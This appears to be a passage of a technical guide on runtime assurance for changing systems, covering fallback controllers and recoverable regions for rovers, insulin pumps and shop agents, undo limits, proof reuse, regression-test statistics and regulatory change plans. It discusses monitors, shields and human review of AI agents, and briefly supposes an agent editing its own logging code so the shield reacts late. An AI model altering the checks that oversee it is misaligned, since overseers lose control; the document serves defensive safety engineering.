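When a monitor raises an alarm, the fallback controller has to take over from whatever situation the agent has created, such as a rover at full speed or a shop with hundreds of unfinished payments. It can reach a safe state only from certain situations, called its recoverable region, and some changes shrink this region without causing a visible fault.

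### One region for each fallback and each system

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region *R* as the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

*s* ∈ *R* ⇒ *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) ∈ *R*

*R* ∩ *U* = ∅

Here β(*s*) is the fallback's command in state *s*, *f* gives the next state, and *U* is the set of unsafe states. The fallback's commands never lead out of the region, which contains no unsafe states, so the system stays safe as long as the fallback is in control.

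Like the tank's shield, the recoverable region doesn't depend on the agent's policy, but it does depend on β and *f*, so engineers need to recompute it if they change the fallback or if the system starts to respond differently. In the water tank, a fallback that only closes the valve has no recoverable region because the tank can run dry, whereas the earlier rule with limits of 10 and 80 litres works from almost any level.

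### A heavier or faster rover

The simulated rover of Phan and colleagues has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and another 0.01 metres allows for obstacles that protrude between two sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore needs this distance to the nearest obstacle:

0.2 + 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.01 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 metres

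From there, the rover stops 21 centimetres from the obstacle. Suppose it carries a load that halves its deceleration when braking, so it needs 0.4 metres to stop instead of 0.2. (This change and the next are illustrations.) If the switching rule still uses the old figure, the rover stops 1 centimetre from the obstacle. That centimetre is the allowance for protruding obstacles, so the rover may already be touching one.

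Maintainers can raise the required distance to 0.61 metres or limit the speed to about 0.57 metres per second, at which the weaker brakes again need only 0.2 metres. But an agent that drives smoothly may never brake hard, so people may not notice the weaker brakes until the fallback takes over.

Suppose instead that new motors raise the top speed to 2.4 metres per second. Tripling the speed multiplies the braking distance by nine, to 1.8 metres, so the fallback needs 2.01 metres in total. The sensors have a range of only 2 metres, so at full speed the rover detects obstacles too late to stop with the required margin. The fallback is unreliable at this speed, and the rover needs a lower speed limit, stronger brakes or better sensors.

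### Regions that engineers estimate by simulation

For many systems, engineers estimate the recoverable region by simulation, which covers only the conditions they try. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot's fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from its path. In a later simulation with a deliberately undertrained agent, it strayed up to 0.936 metres, because the track had sharp turns that the analysis had not covered. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit, but the margin shrank from 32 centimetres to 6.

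A single region that covers all conditions can be so small that the fallback takes over too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a separate region for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the software uses only the regions for the stretch ahead and requires the robot to be inside all of them. It also has several fallbacks with different settings, and the agent may continue as long as at least one can recover the robot.

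This check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so it is fast enough to run at every step. But it relies on a range of conditions that engineers chose at design time.

### When stopping cannot undo an earlier action

A rover is usually safe once it stops, but stopping an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, may not be enough because insulin already in the body keeps lowering blood glucose. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The fallback can only switch the pump off and cannot counteract an excessive dose.

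The switching rule therefore has to simulate the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again. The state is recoverable only if the lowest value is at least 4 millimoles per litre. The current reading is not enough to determine this. Suppose that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre and that nothing else affects it. A patient at 7 will fall to 5, which is safe, if one unit is still active, but to 3, which is too low, if two units are.

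The region also depends on the patient. If the patient becomes twice as sensitive to insulin, one active unit is enough to lower glucose from 7 to 3, even though the agent, the pump and the fallback have not changed.

Phan and colleagues use a definition of recoverability that covers only low glucose. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely, so switching the pump off is safe only for a limited time. Someone has to decide in advance who or what takes over after that.

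### What a software agent leaves behind

Stopping a language-model agent prevents new calls, but as with a rollback, software can restore the outside world only in part, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out. The fallback for a software agent therefore needs a list of everything that the agent has started:

| What the agent leaves behind | What can happen after it stops | What the fallback has to do |
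|---|---|---|
| A running or scheduled process | A script goes on deleting files | End the process and remove it from the schedule |
| A sent message | The recipient acts on it | Send a correction |
| A payment | The bank completes it | Cancel it in time or ask for the money back |
| A delegated subtask | Another agent carries on | Stop that agent and withdraw its access |
| A service that depends on the agent | Urgent requests receive no answer | Provide a basic service or alert a person |

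The last row is the software equivalent of the tank. At first, a shop may use its agent only to draft replies, so stopping it does no harm. A year later, the agent may be the only one that responds to fraud warnings. The safe state has changed, so the fallback now has to keep responding to those warnings.

#### A faster agent can outrun its fallback

Suppose that the shop can cancel a refund within 30 minutes, that staff need up to 5 minutes to notice a problem, and that the fallback can cancel 10 refunds a minute. If the agent pays *n* refunds in one burst, the fallback can cancel all of them only if

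5 + *n*/10 ≤ 30

The limit is therefore 250 refunds. An agent that handles one customer at a time is unlikely to reach it, but an update that lets the agent run 500 subtasks in parallel could exceed it in seconds. The shield can prevent this by capping refunds in progress at 250. If the operators add a tool for instant payments, there is no longer a 30-minute window for cancelling them, so the fallback cannot stop any of them.

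#### An undo command can damage later work

Some actions have no undo command, but another action can offset them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a wrong notification, and contrasts this with irreversible actions such as completed financial settlements. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automate such repairs. SagaLLM plans an offsetting action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records executed actions in a stack so that an "undo agent" can revert them.

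*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and very few of those mechanisms could reverse effects outside the agent.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. The software must have a complete record of that state, the agent's account must be allowed to restore it without anyone's help, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by any outsider. The two researchers labelled 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible. This count is uncertain because one of them reviewed labels with AI assistance, and only 75 of the 148 ratings from that review matched the original labels.

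Their experiments with undo procedures are more informative. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

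In Git, a system that records versions of files, the usual command for undoing the agent's latest change worked until a colleague added another change. The same command then removed the colleague's change from the current version history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that nothing had changed in the meantime prevented this. These small tests on selected cases show that a fallback can stop working because other people have continued to use the system, but they do not show how often recovery fails in practice.

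### Checking a way out at run time

The fallbacks so far need a region that engineers have worked out in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, developed an alternative that verifies each escape plan just before the system might need it. Neither the agent nor the program that writes the plans has to be verified. Only the checker must be correct, and it always keeps one approved plan in storage. At every step, the system works as follows:

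1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The planning program adds further commands that should lead to safety.
3. The checker simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if every state is safe and the system can repeat the last command forever without danger.
4. If the checker accepts the sequence, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
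5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only command left.

Suppose the rover is driving at 0.8 metres per second, 0.5 metres from a wall, and the agent proposes to continue for another tenth of a second. The rover would travel 0.08 metres in that time and then need 0.2 metres to brake. With the margin of 0.21 metres, the plan "continue, then brake" needs 0.49 metres, so the checker accepts it. One step later, the wall is 0.42 metres away and the agent again proposes to continue. The new plan also needs 0.49 metres, so the checker rejects it. The rover carries out the rest of the old plan, which is to brake, and stops 0.22 metres from the wall.

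The proof goes step by step from an initial safe plan. If the checker accepts a new plan, that plan is safe. If it rejects the new plan, the rest of the old one is still safe, because the checker has already simulated it to the end. The system therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the agent and the planning program produce. A checker that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps control throughout if it always leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the checker always accepts it.

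They tested the method in simulation. Twelve robots had to cross a circle without coming closer than 1.7 units to each other. The checker rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived with a minimum distance of 1.724. In the second study, F-16 aircraft flew towards each other and used neural networks for collision avoidance that were designed for two aircraft. The required distance was 1,500 feet:

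| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with run-time checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the run-time checks allowed much more direct routes.

#### What this solves for a changing system

Run-time checks suit systems that change often. If engineers update the model to reflect the rover's weaker brakes, the next check uses the new model, and nobody has to compute a new region. But the method still needs an accurate model, and the stored plan may come from the old one. If the rover picks up the load when it is 0.42 metres from the wall, the stored plan stops it 2 centimetres away. The software should therefore recheck the stored plan whenever the model changes, and do so before the rover accepts the load, while there is still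 time to find another plan.

Computing time is another limitation. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which implies less than 4 times for 15 aircraft on one processor, so it could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. A slow check does not make the system unsafe, because the stored plan continues, but the agent loses control unnecessarily.

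A newer algorithm called gatekeeper reduces the number of interventions. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), it searches for the longest time the agent can stay in control before the fallback has to take over. The software then follows the resulting plan until the next update.

For a software agent, a shield could similarly block a process from starting until it has checked a command that ends the process. The simulation is difficult because a payment service, for example, rarely provides a model of everything a payment triggers. *POLAR* describes checking tool calls against the current state without simulating the complete state afterwards.

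### Returning control to the agent

A rule that returned control as soon as the rover was barely recoverable would soon hand it back to the fallback. The rover of Phan and colleagues therefore needs more distance for the return than for the handover:

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 metres

The additional 0.4 metres is how far the rover travels at top speed in five 0.1-second steps. This rule also depends on the top speed, so it becomes outdated if the top speed changes. At top speeds above about 1.7 metres per second, the required distance exceeds the sensors' range, and the agent would never regain control.

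Other systems use different conditions for returning control to the agent. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the fallback takes over when an instability index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index is below 0.1. After their rover makes an emergency stop, a person has to confirm that the agent may continue. In 2025, Jäger and colleagues made the fallback keep control for 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations, but this fixed wait slowed the robot down. In 2026, they replaced it with a test of whether the robot is well inside a stable region.

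Repeated switching is not necessarily unsafe for the rover, because the switching rule still checks every command, but it can keep the rover from reaching its target. With a software agent, it can do direct harm. For example, a customer may receive a series of contradictory emails if the fallback corrects the agent's messages each time it takes over. It is sensible to limit how often the agent can regain control, for instance to three times in an hour, and then let a person decide whether to hand control back again.

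#### The agent may have changed in the meantime

If the rule for returning control to the agent relies on a simulation of the agent, the result applies only to the simulated version. If the agent learns while the fallback is in control, engineers therefore have to simulate its latest version. If the agent has also gained a tool or become faster, they have to check the recoverable region again before returning control.

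An unchanged agent can also be dangerous if its information is outdated. Suppose the agent pays a refund, and operators then restore its memory to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit this kind of repetition. Before the agent resumes work, it should receive a list of what it did before the handover and what the fallback has done since.

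### A drill after every change

A fallback may go unused for months, so maintainers need to test it deliberately. Nesti and colleagues replaced the agent's commands with a constant speed close to the rover's maximum of 3 metres per second and drove it towards a wall. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and in another test they doubled the agent's speed commands. A similar drill could follow every change to the agent, its tools, the fallback or the surrounding system:

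1. **Write down the prediction.** State how far the rover should travel before it stops, or how long the fallback should need to cancel all open refunds.
2. **Choose the hardest permitted case.** Use the highest speed, the heaviest load or the largest number of open tasks that the change allows. Start near the edge of the recoverable region, in a simulator or with a soft obstacle if a failure could do damage.
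3. **Make the agent uncooperative.** Let it send bad commands or none at all, so that the fallback cannot depend on its help.
4. **Trigger the real switching rule.** Pressing a separate stop button would not test whether the rule reacts in time.
5. **Measure the result.** If the rover needs 0.4 metres to stop from 0.8 metres per second, its real deceleration is 0.8² / (2 × 0.4) = 0.8 metres per second squared, half the published value.
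6. **Look for activity that continues.** With a software agent, use test accounts and include a scheduled process, a delegated subtask and a pending payment. Let a colleague edit one of the agent's files before the fallback tries to restore it. An hour later, check what is still running.
7. **Return control.** Use the agent's current version and count how often control changes hands again.

A few drills cannot cover the whole boundary of the region, so simulations should supplement them. Nesti and colleagues tested many states along the estimated boundary for their pendulum, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed.

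The following signs suggest that a fallback has become inadequate, even if no accident has happened:

| Sign | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| A measured distance or time is worse than predicted | The system has changed, or the analysis missed a case |
| The fallback needs more distance than the sensors cover, or more time than a cancellation allows | The agent has become too fast for it |
| The fallback takes over more often although the agent is unchanged | Conditions have moved the system closer to the edge of the region |
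| Control never returns, or soon passes back to the fallback | The return rule uses old values, or the agent has become worse |
| Processes or other agents continue after the stop | The fallback's list of open tasks is incomplete |
| Undo commands increasingly need a person's help | Other people now build on the agent's work |
| A drill interrupts an important service | Stopping the agent is no longer safe |

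Until engineers find the cause, they should restrict the agent to conditions in which the fallback still works. For the rover with the heavy load, this means driving no faster than 0.57 metres per second.

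## Decide what to verify again after a change

Engineers use *change-impact analysis* to find out which evidence a change affects, so that they can keep the rest. They need to repeat some checks because they would otherwise soon be relying on evidence about an earlier version of the system. But if they repeated every proof, test and drill after each change, a frequently updated agent would spend most of its time waiting.

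This requires a record of what each piece of evidence depends on. An *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, can serve as that record. For the shop's agent from the earlier examples, one entry might look like this:

```
Claim:        The fallback can cancel every open refund in time.
Evidence:     Proof that the shield caps open refunds at 250
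              Drill: the fallback cancelled 10 refunds a minute
Assumptions:  The refund tool is the only way to pay money out
              The bank allows 30 minutes for a cancellation
              Staff notice a problem within 5 minutes
              The shield's count of open refunds is up to date
```

If any of the four assumptions stops being true, the claim is no longer supported, even though the proof is correct and the drill went well.

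### From the change to the missing evidence

With such a record, maintainers can handle a change as follows:

1. **Record the change.** Note what changed, who or what changed it, and the exact versions before and after. Include changes that nobody in the organisation made. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, point out that an agent can fail without any edit by its users, because a supplier updates the model, a tool returns different fields or a permission expires.
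2. **Find the assumptions it touches.** The earlier table of six assumptions and four kinds of change is a starting point.
3. **Mark the evidence that relied on them as lapsed.** If another claim rests on that evidence, it lapses too. Continue until no further claim is affected. If nobody knows what a test result depended on, treat it as lapsed.
4. **Restrict the agent.** Do this as soon as the evidence lapses, not after the analysis is complete. Maintainers can keep a new tool blocked, return to the previous version, allow only reversible actions or hand control to the fallback.
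5. **Close the gaps.** For each lapsed item, look for the cheapest check that would restore it, and repeat the original work only if there is none.
6. **Lift the restriction.** Store the new evidence with the versions it applies to.

### Three changes to the shop's agent

Suppose the shop's agent gets new model weights, then a tool for instant payments, and then an edit to the logging code, which now writes entries in batches every five minutes to save storage costs.

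| Evidence | New weights | New payment tool | Edited logging code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for the worst-case shield | Keep | Repeat with the new action | Repeat if the shield reads the log |
| Check for dangerous combinations of tools | Keep | Repeat | Keep |
| Alarm thresholds calibrated on past behaviour | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat if the scores come from the log |
| Tests of the agent's behaviour | Repeat | Repeat, because the agent has a new option | Keep if they do not use the log |
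| Fallback drill | Repeat if the agent has become faster | Repeat, because nobody can cancel an instant payment | Repeat if the fallback finds open refunds in the log |

**The weight update** doesn't affect the shield's proof, because that proof covers every policy, but measurements made on the old weights can't be relied on for the new ones. The shop can keep running the old version until the new one has passed its tests. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, the agent needs tighter limits until the tests are complete.

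**Adding the payment tool** invalidates more evidence but is easier to control. As long as the shield blocks the tool, the agent can do exactly what it could do before. Operators should also keep the tool's description out of the model's input until they enable the tool, because the description may change the model's behavior even if the model never calls the tool.

**The logging edit** can make the shield react too late if the shield counts open refunds from the log, though many organisations would not treat it as a safety change. If the agent pays 100 refunds a minute, the count can be 500 behind, and nearly 750 refunds may be open before the shield reacts. The fallback cancels 10 a minute, so it would need about 75 minutes to cancel them all, and the bank allows only 30. The claim in the example then fails because its last assumption no longer holds.

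The best repair is for the shield to keep its own count. Until it does, the operators can restore the old logging code, which takes minutes and makes the old evidence applicable again. If the agent made the edit, they also have to close a gap in the write boundary. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists the logging configuration among the things that an agent proposing a change should not control.

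### Contracts between components

After one component changes, engineers have to recheck the others unless they know what the others rely on. *Assume-guarantee contracts* state this for each component, giving an assumption *A* about its surroundings and a guarantee *G* that holds whenever *A* does. Engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that its assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and known facts about the environment.

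A new component with the contract (*A*′, *G*′) can replace an old one without any new proof about the rest of the system if

*A* ⇒ *A*′ and *G*′ ⇒ *G*

In other words, the new component must work wherever the old one did and promise at least as much.

Suppose the water tank's gauge is guaranteed to read within half a litre of the true level as long as the water is below 40 degrees Celsius. The shield relies on this accuracy, so it forbids opening the valve above a reading of 92.5 litres instead of 93. A new gauge that is accurate to 0.3 litres up to 60 degrees meets both conditions, so the shield's proof still holds. A cheaper gauge that is accurate only to 2 litres fails the second condition, so engineers have to lower the limit to 91 litres and adjust the shield's other limits in the same way.

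Contracts can also be circular. The gauge may work only while its sensor is under water, and the shield may guarantee that the sensor stays under water only if the gauge works. The usual solution is to let each component's guarantee at one time step depend only on what the other component guaranteed up to the previous step. The proof then proceeds one step at a time from a safe initial state.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) tests a similar approach on groups of vehicles in which a disturbance to one vehicle must not grow as it passes along the line. When a new group joined an already trained system, reusing the existing controllers and some of their local certificates cut verification from 236 seconds to 61. With 50 vehicles, a method that verified only selected components took 1,108 seconds on average, while complete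 retraining and verification did not finish in four hours.

Contracts cover only the connections that somebody wrote down. If new logging code slows down the computer that also runs the shield, commands may arrive late even though the logging contract has no timing requirement.

### Reuse earlier proofs about a neural network

Some systems rely on a proof about the network itself, for example that a classifier gives an image the same label however its pixels vary within a small range. A weight update invalidates such a proof, but the new proof may resemble the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses this similarity.

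The underlying verifier calculates a lower bound on the network's safety margin over all permitted inputs. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If the bound is too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, such as "this neuron is active" and "this neuron is inactive", and tries again with each. The splits form a tree, and finding useful ones takes much of the time. To verify the updated network, IVAN removes the splits that helped little from the old tree and starts with the rest. In a small worked example, this reduced the number of bound calculations from nine to three.

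IVAN recalculates the bounds at the tree's leaves for the new network. It therefore reuses the search for a proof but not the conclusion, and a badly chosen tree slows verification without making an unsafe network pass.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The best single case took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54. The table shows the speed-ups for five image classifiers. The first two columns concern *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits. For the other columns, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to the stated percentage.

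| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

A value below 1 means that reuse was slower than starting again. This happened for four of the five networks at 10%, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Random changes to every weight are harsher than most real updates, but an agent that has learned for months may well have moved that far from the version first verified. Starting from the most recent proof instead of the original one helps.

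If an update alters only the last layer, engineers can calculate in advance whether the old tree will still work. Ugare and colleagues prove that it will if

‖*E*‖ ≤ |*m*| / (‖*C*‖ · η)

Here *E* is the change in the last layer's weights, *m* is the margin in the old proof, *C* is the vector that defines the property, and η is the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer. With a margin of 6, signals no larger than 20 and a *C* of length 1, the property still holds for any change of size up to 0.3. A property with a wider margin can therefore survive larger updates.

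A supplier may not want to reveal its model's weights to the people who need to know how much they changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that an updated model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, for instance by a limited amount or in a limited number of weights. Such a proof establishes that an update is small or simple, but not that it is safe, unless a margin like the one above is also known.

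Later work has extended proof reuse without removing its limits. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports clear improvements when the updated network violates the property, but no advantage over IVAN when the property holds. Finding violations sooner is still useful after an update, because it lets engineers reject a faulty version sooner.

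Engineers may also need to run new queries on an unchanged network, for example after the specification changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a verifier can reuse combinations of cases it has already ruled out, and states when this is sound. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied an existing method that stores regions of a network's intermediate values from which the property is certain to hold. If the values for a new query fall inside a stored region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The method made verification up to 1.91 times as fast for some networks and up to 14% slower for others. Das and colleagues therefore try 200 sample queries first and reuse proofs only where this is likely to save time.

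All these image and collision-avoidance networks are small; those in the IVAN study had between 300 and about 9,500 neurons. Language models are much larger, and nobody can write "the agent refuses unreasonable refunds" as a range of numerical inputs and outputs. Proof reuse is therefore an option for a small learned controller but not for the shop's agent.

Another approach is to verify less at a time, as with the run-time checks of escape plans for fallback controllers. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate during operation, but only for the states the system could reach next. The controller can therefore change without a new proof for all states.

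### Regression tests and the limit of testing

Engineers have to rely on tests for behaviour they cannot prove correct. *Regression tests* are stored cases that engineers run again after a change to check whether anything that worked before has stopped working. With a record of dependencies, they can start with the cases the change is most likely to affect and run the full set before release.

Like the admission gate's test cases, the stored cases have to be outside the agent's control. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also recommends running the final evaluation on inputs that nobody used during development.

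The criterion for passing a test also matters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Part of the argument is that the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one. This is easy to satisfy on a small test. If the old version fails in one of 500 runs and the new version in five of 500, the difference is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.2), although the failure rate may have risen fivefold. It is safer to require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated tolerance. The paper uses this stricter test in another argument, which compares an AI system with the human process it replaces.

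Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence follows from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

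Suppose the agent changes after every 500 trials. Even if all 500 succeed, that version's failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. At 1,000 refunds a day, that would mean six bad refunds daily. Even if the agent passes every test for years, testing alone will not give a better bound for the current version.

Adding up the trials of successive versions limits only their average failure rate. If ten versions each have 500 successful trials and no failures, the combined 5,000 trials suggest a bound of 0.06% on that average. The same result is compatible with nine perfect versions and a current version that fails 0.6% of the time. To apply the 0.06% bound to the current version, engineers would need separate grounds to believe that the last change did not make it worse.

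The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Regression tests usually don't meet these assumptions, because engineers choose them based on past failures. If 500 test conversations follow only ten scripts, and the script alone determines the outcome, they count as only ten trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

Engineers can get around the limit in three ways. They can run more trials per version, which is practical in a simulator: 3,000 two-minute trials take 100 hours on one computer, but only one hour on 100 computers. They can also make the agent change less often. Finally, they can use a shield to prevent the worst outcomes, so that the tests only have to cover failures the shop can afford. For example, a cap of 50 dollars per refund limits the loss from six bad refunds a day to 300 dollars, although it doesn't make bad refunds less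 frequent.

### What regulators let a developer change

Regulators also have to decide what to verify again when a developer updates an approved product. Their approaches to aircraft, medical devices in the US and high-risk AI systems in the EU differ mainly in who examines a planned change and whether the product may learn while in use.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their marketing application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop,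 validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For an artificial pancreas, a plan might cover retraining the glucose predictor on new patient data, provided it meets a required accuracy, but would not cover adding a function the plan doesn't describe.

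**High-risk AI systems in the EU.** The AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

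This resembles the American plan, but for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the list of planned changes before the system goes on the market. The Act also treats anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider, if the system remains high-risk. A company that adds a powerful tool to an agent it bought may therefore take on the original provider's duties.

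Aviation authorities have been more cautious about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and then stay frozen, and excludes learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* likewise separates "learned" systems, which are static, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Engineers can still use flight data to retrain a model on the ground, then put the new version through the normal approval process for design changes.

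An agent that learns within planned limits could fit the American or the European approach. An agent that writes its own tools fits neither very well, because a plan cannot describe a change nobody has foreseen. The plan can still specify the type of change and the test each change must pass, as an admission gate does, but a regulator would then have to trust the gate.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

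Levy and Berger describe how the legal department of a large aerospace company came to rely on an agent its own staff had built. When someone asked how they would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. Several papers from 2026 propose updating the assurance case automatically, so that a change triggers the necessary checks.

In Levy and Berger's version, each agent has a map of its dependencies and a "readiness contract", a list of minimum conditions such as "the source documents are available", "each tool returns the expected fields" and "the agent has a responsible owner". Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. If an important agent fails a check, the software can restrict its use until someone fixes the problem.

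The researchers tried a prototype on six scenarios, and it reached the expected decision in all six. In two, the expected decision was that the available evidence was inconclusive. They wrote both the scenarios and the expected decisions, and did not measure false alarms. The prototype is built on a language model, so it can deteriorate in the same ways as the agents it checks.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest building a runtime monitor for every important assumption that engineers can observe. In the refund example, one monitor would compare the shield's count of open refunds with the bank's and raise an alarm when the two differ, possibly long before the shop loses money. They would also limit the agent to reversible actions while a question about the requirements is open and nobody is available to answer it.

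In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, Britto (2026) proposes linking an agent's authority to evidence. An agent might be allowed to prepare a software change with little evidence, merge it with more, and deploy it only with a person's approval. If evidence became invalid, the agent would automatically lose the permission that depended on it. Britto presents this as a research agenda and has not built the system.

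Dykstra proposes testing such systems by measuring their *invalidation latency*, the time they take after a change to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors can measure it by deliberately changing a tool's permissions or cutting off a data source. If the latency is two hours and the agent pays 10 refunds a minute, it pays 1,200 refunds on the basis of lapsed evidence. The latency is more informative than a statement that assurance is "continuous", and an organisation can measure it before automating anything.

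### Can review keep pace?

The main objection to all this is that agents change faster than people can review the changes. Dykstra observes that organisations designed their meetings, sign-offs and audits for the speed of human work, and that agents' output overwhelms these processes. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment to become the scarcest resource in software development.

If an agent proposes 40 changes a day and a careful review takes half an hour, one reviewer can handle 16 changes in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 24 a day. After ten working days, 240 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 working days for review. The reviewer will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. Dykstra warns that a person who merely clicks "approve" becomes a "liability sink", who takes the blame for decisions without being able to judge them.

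Using language models as reviewers increases review capacity, but their mistakes, like those of duplicate monitors, may not be independent. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a reviewer who works from the same incomplete requirements as the author can miss the same problems.

Reducing the number of changes that a person must review is more effective. If 36 of the 40 changes affect only notes and instructions inside the write boundary, they leave the shield's guarantee intact, and the admission gate can test them automatically. A person then needs two hours to review the other four, which affect tools, permissions, logging or the specification. The gate's tests still have the statistical limits described above, so this works only if the shield covers the harms that the shop cannot accept.

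Operators can also combine a week's changes into one release and run the 3,000 trials once. If the release fails because of a single change among 40, they can find that change by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates, which takes about six rounds. This method can miss a failure caused only by a combination of changes.

Finally, operators can let the agent change only as fast as they can review the changes. The agent may propose any number of changes, but it keeps running the last approved version until the next one is approved. A backlog then delays improvements without weakening the evidence for the version in use. Competitors who skip the reviews may improve their agents faster, so operators will be under pressure to abandon this rule.

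The rule also cannot delay changes that come from outside. If a supplier replaces the model overnight or a bank shortens its cancellation period, the evidence lapses at once, even if no one is free to review it. Operators can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to keep old versions available and announce changes in advance. For the remaining changes, the agent's software should compare the versions it depends on with those in the assurance case each time it starts a task, and restrict the agent if they differ.

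## Match the agent's permissions to the capabilities that were tested

Comparing version numbers will reveal a replaced model, but an agent can also go beyond what was tested without any version number changing. Suppose the shop's operators tested its agent on tasks of up to 20 steps, and it now settles disputes that take 500 steps. If it makes a harmful mistake in 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one mistake per task rises from 2% to 39%.

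Under *capability-indexed assurance*, an approval covers only a stated range of tested capabilities and lapses as soon as the agent leaves that range. This is a stricter kind of assurance case, or *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties a safety case to a given operational context, which here includes the agent's own capabilities.

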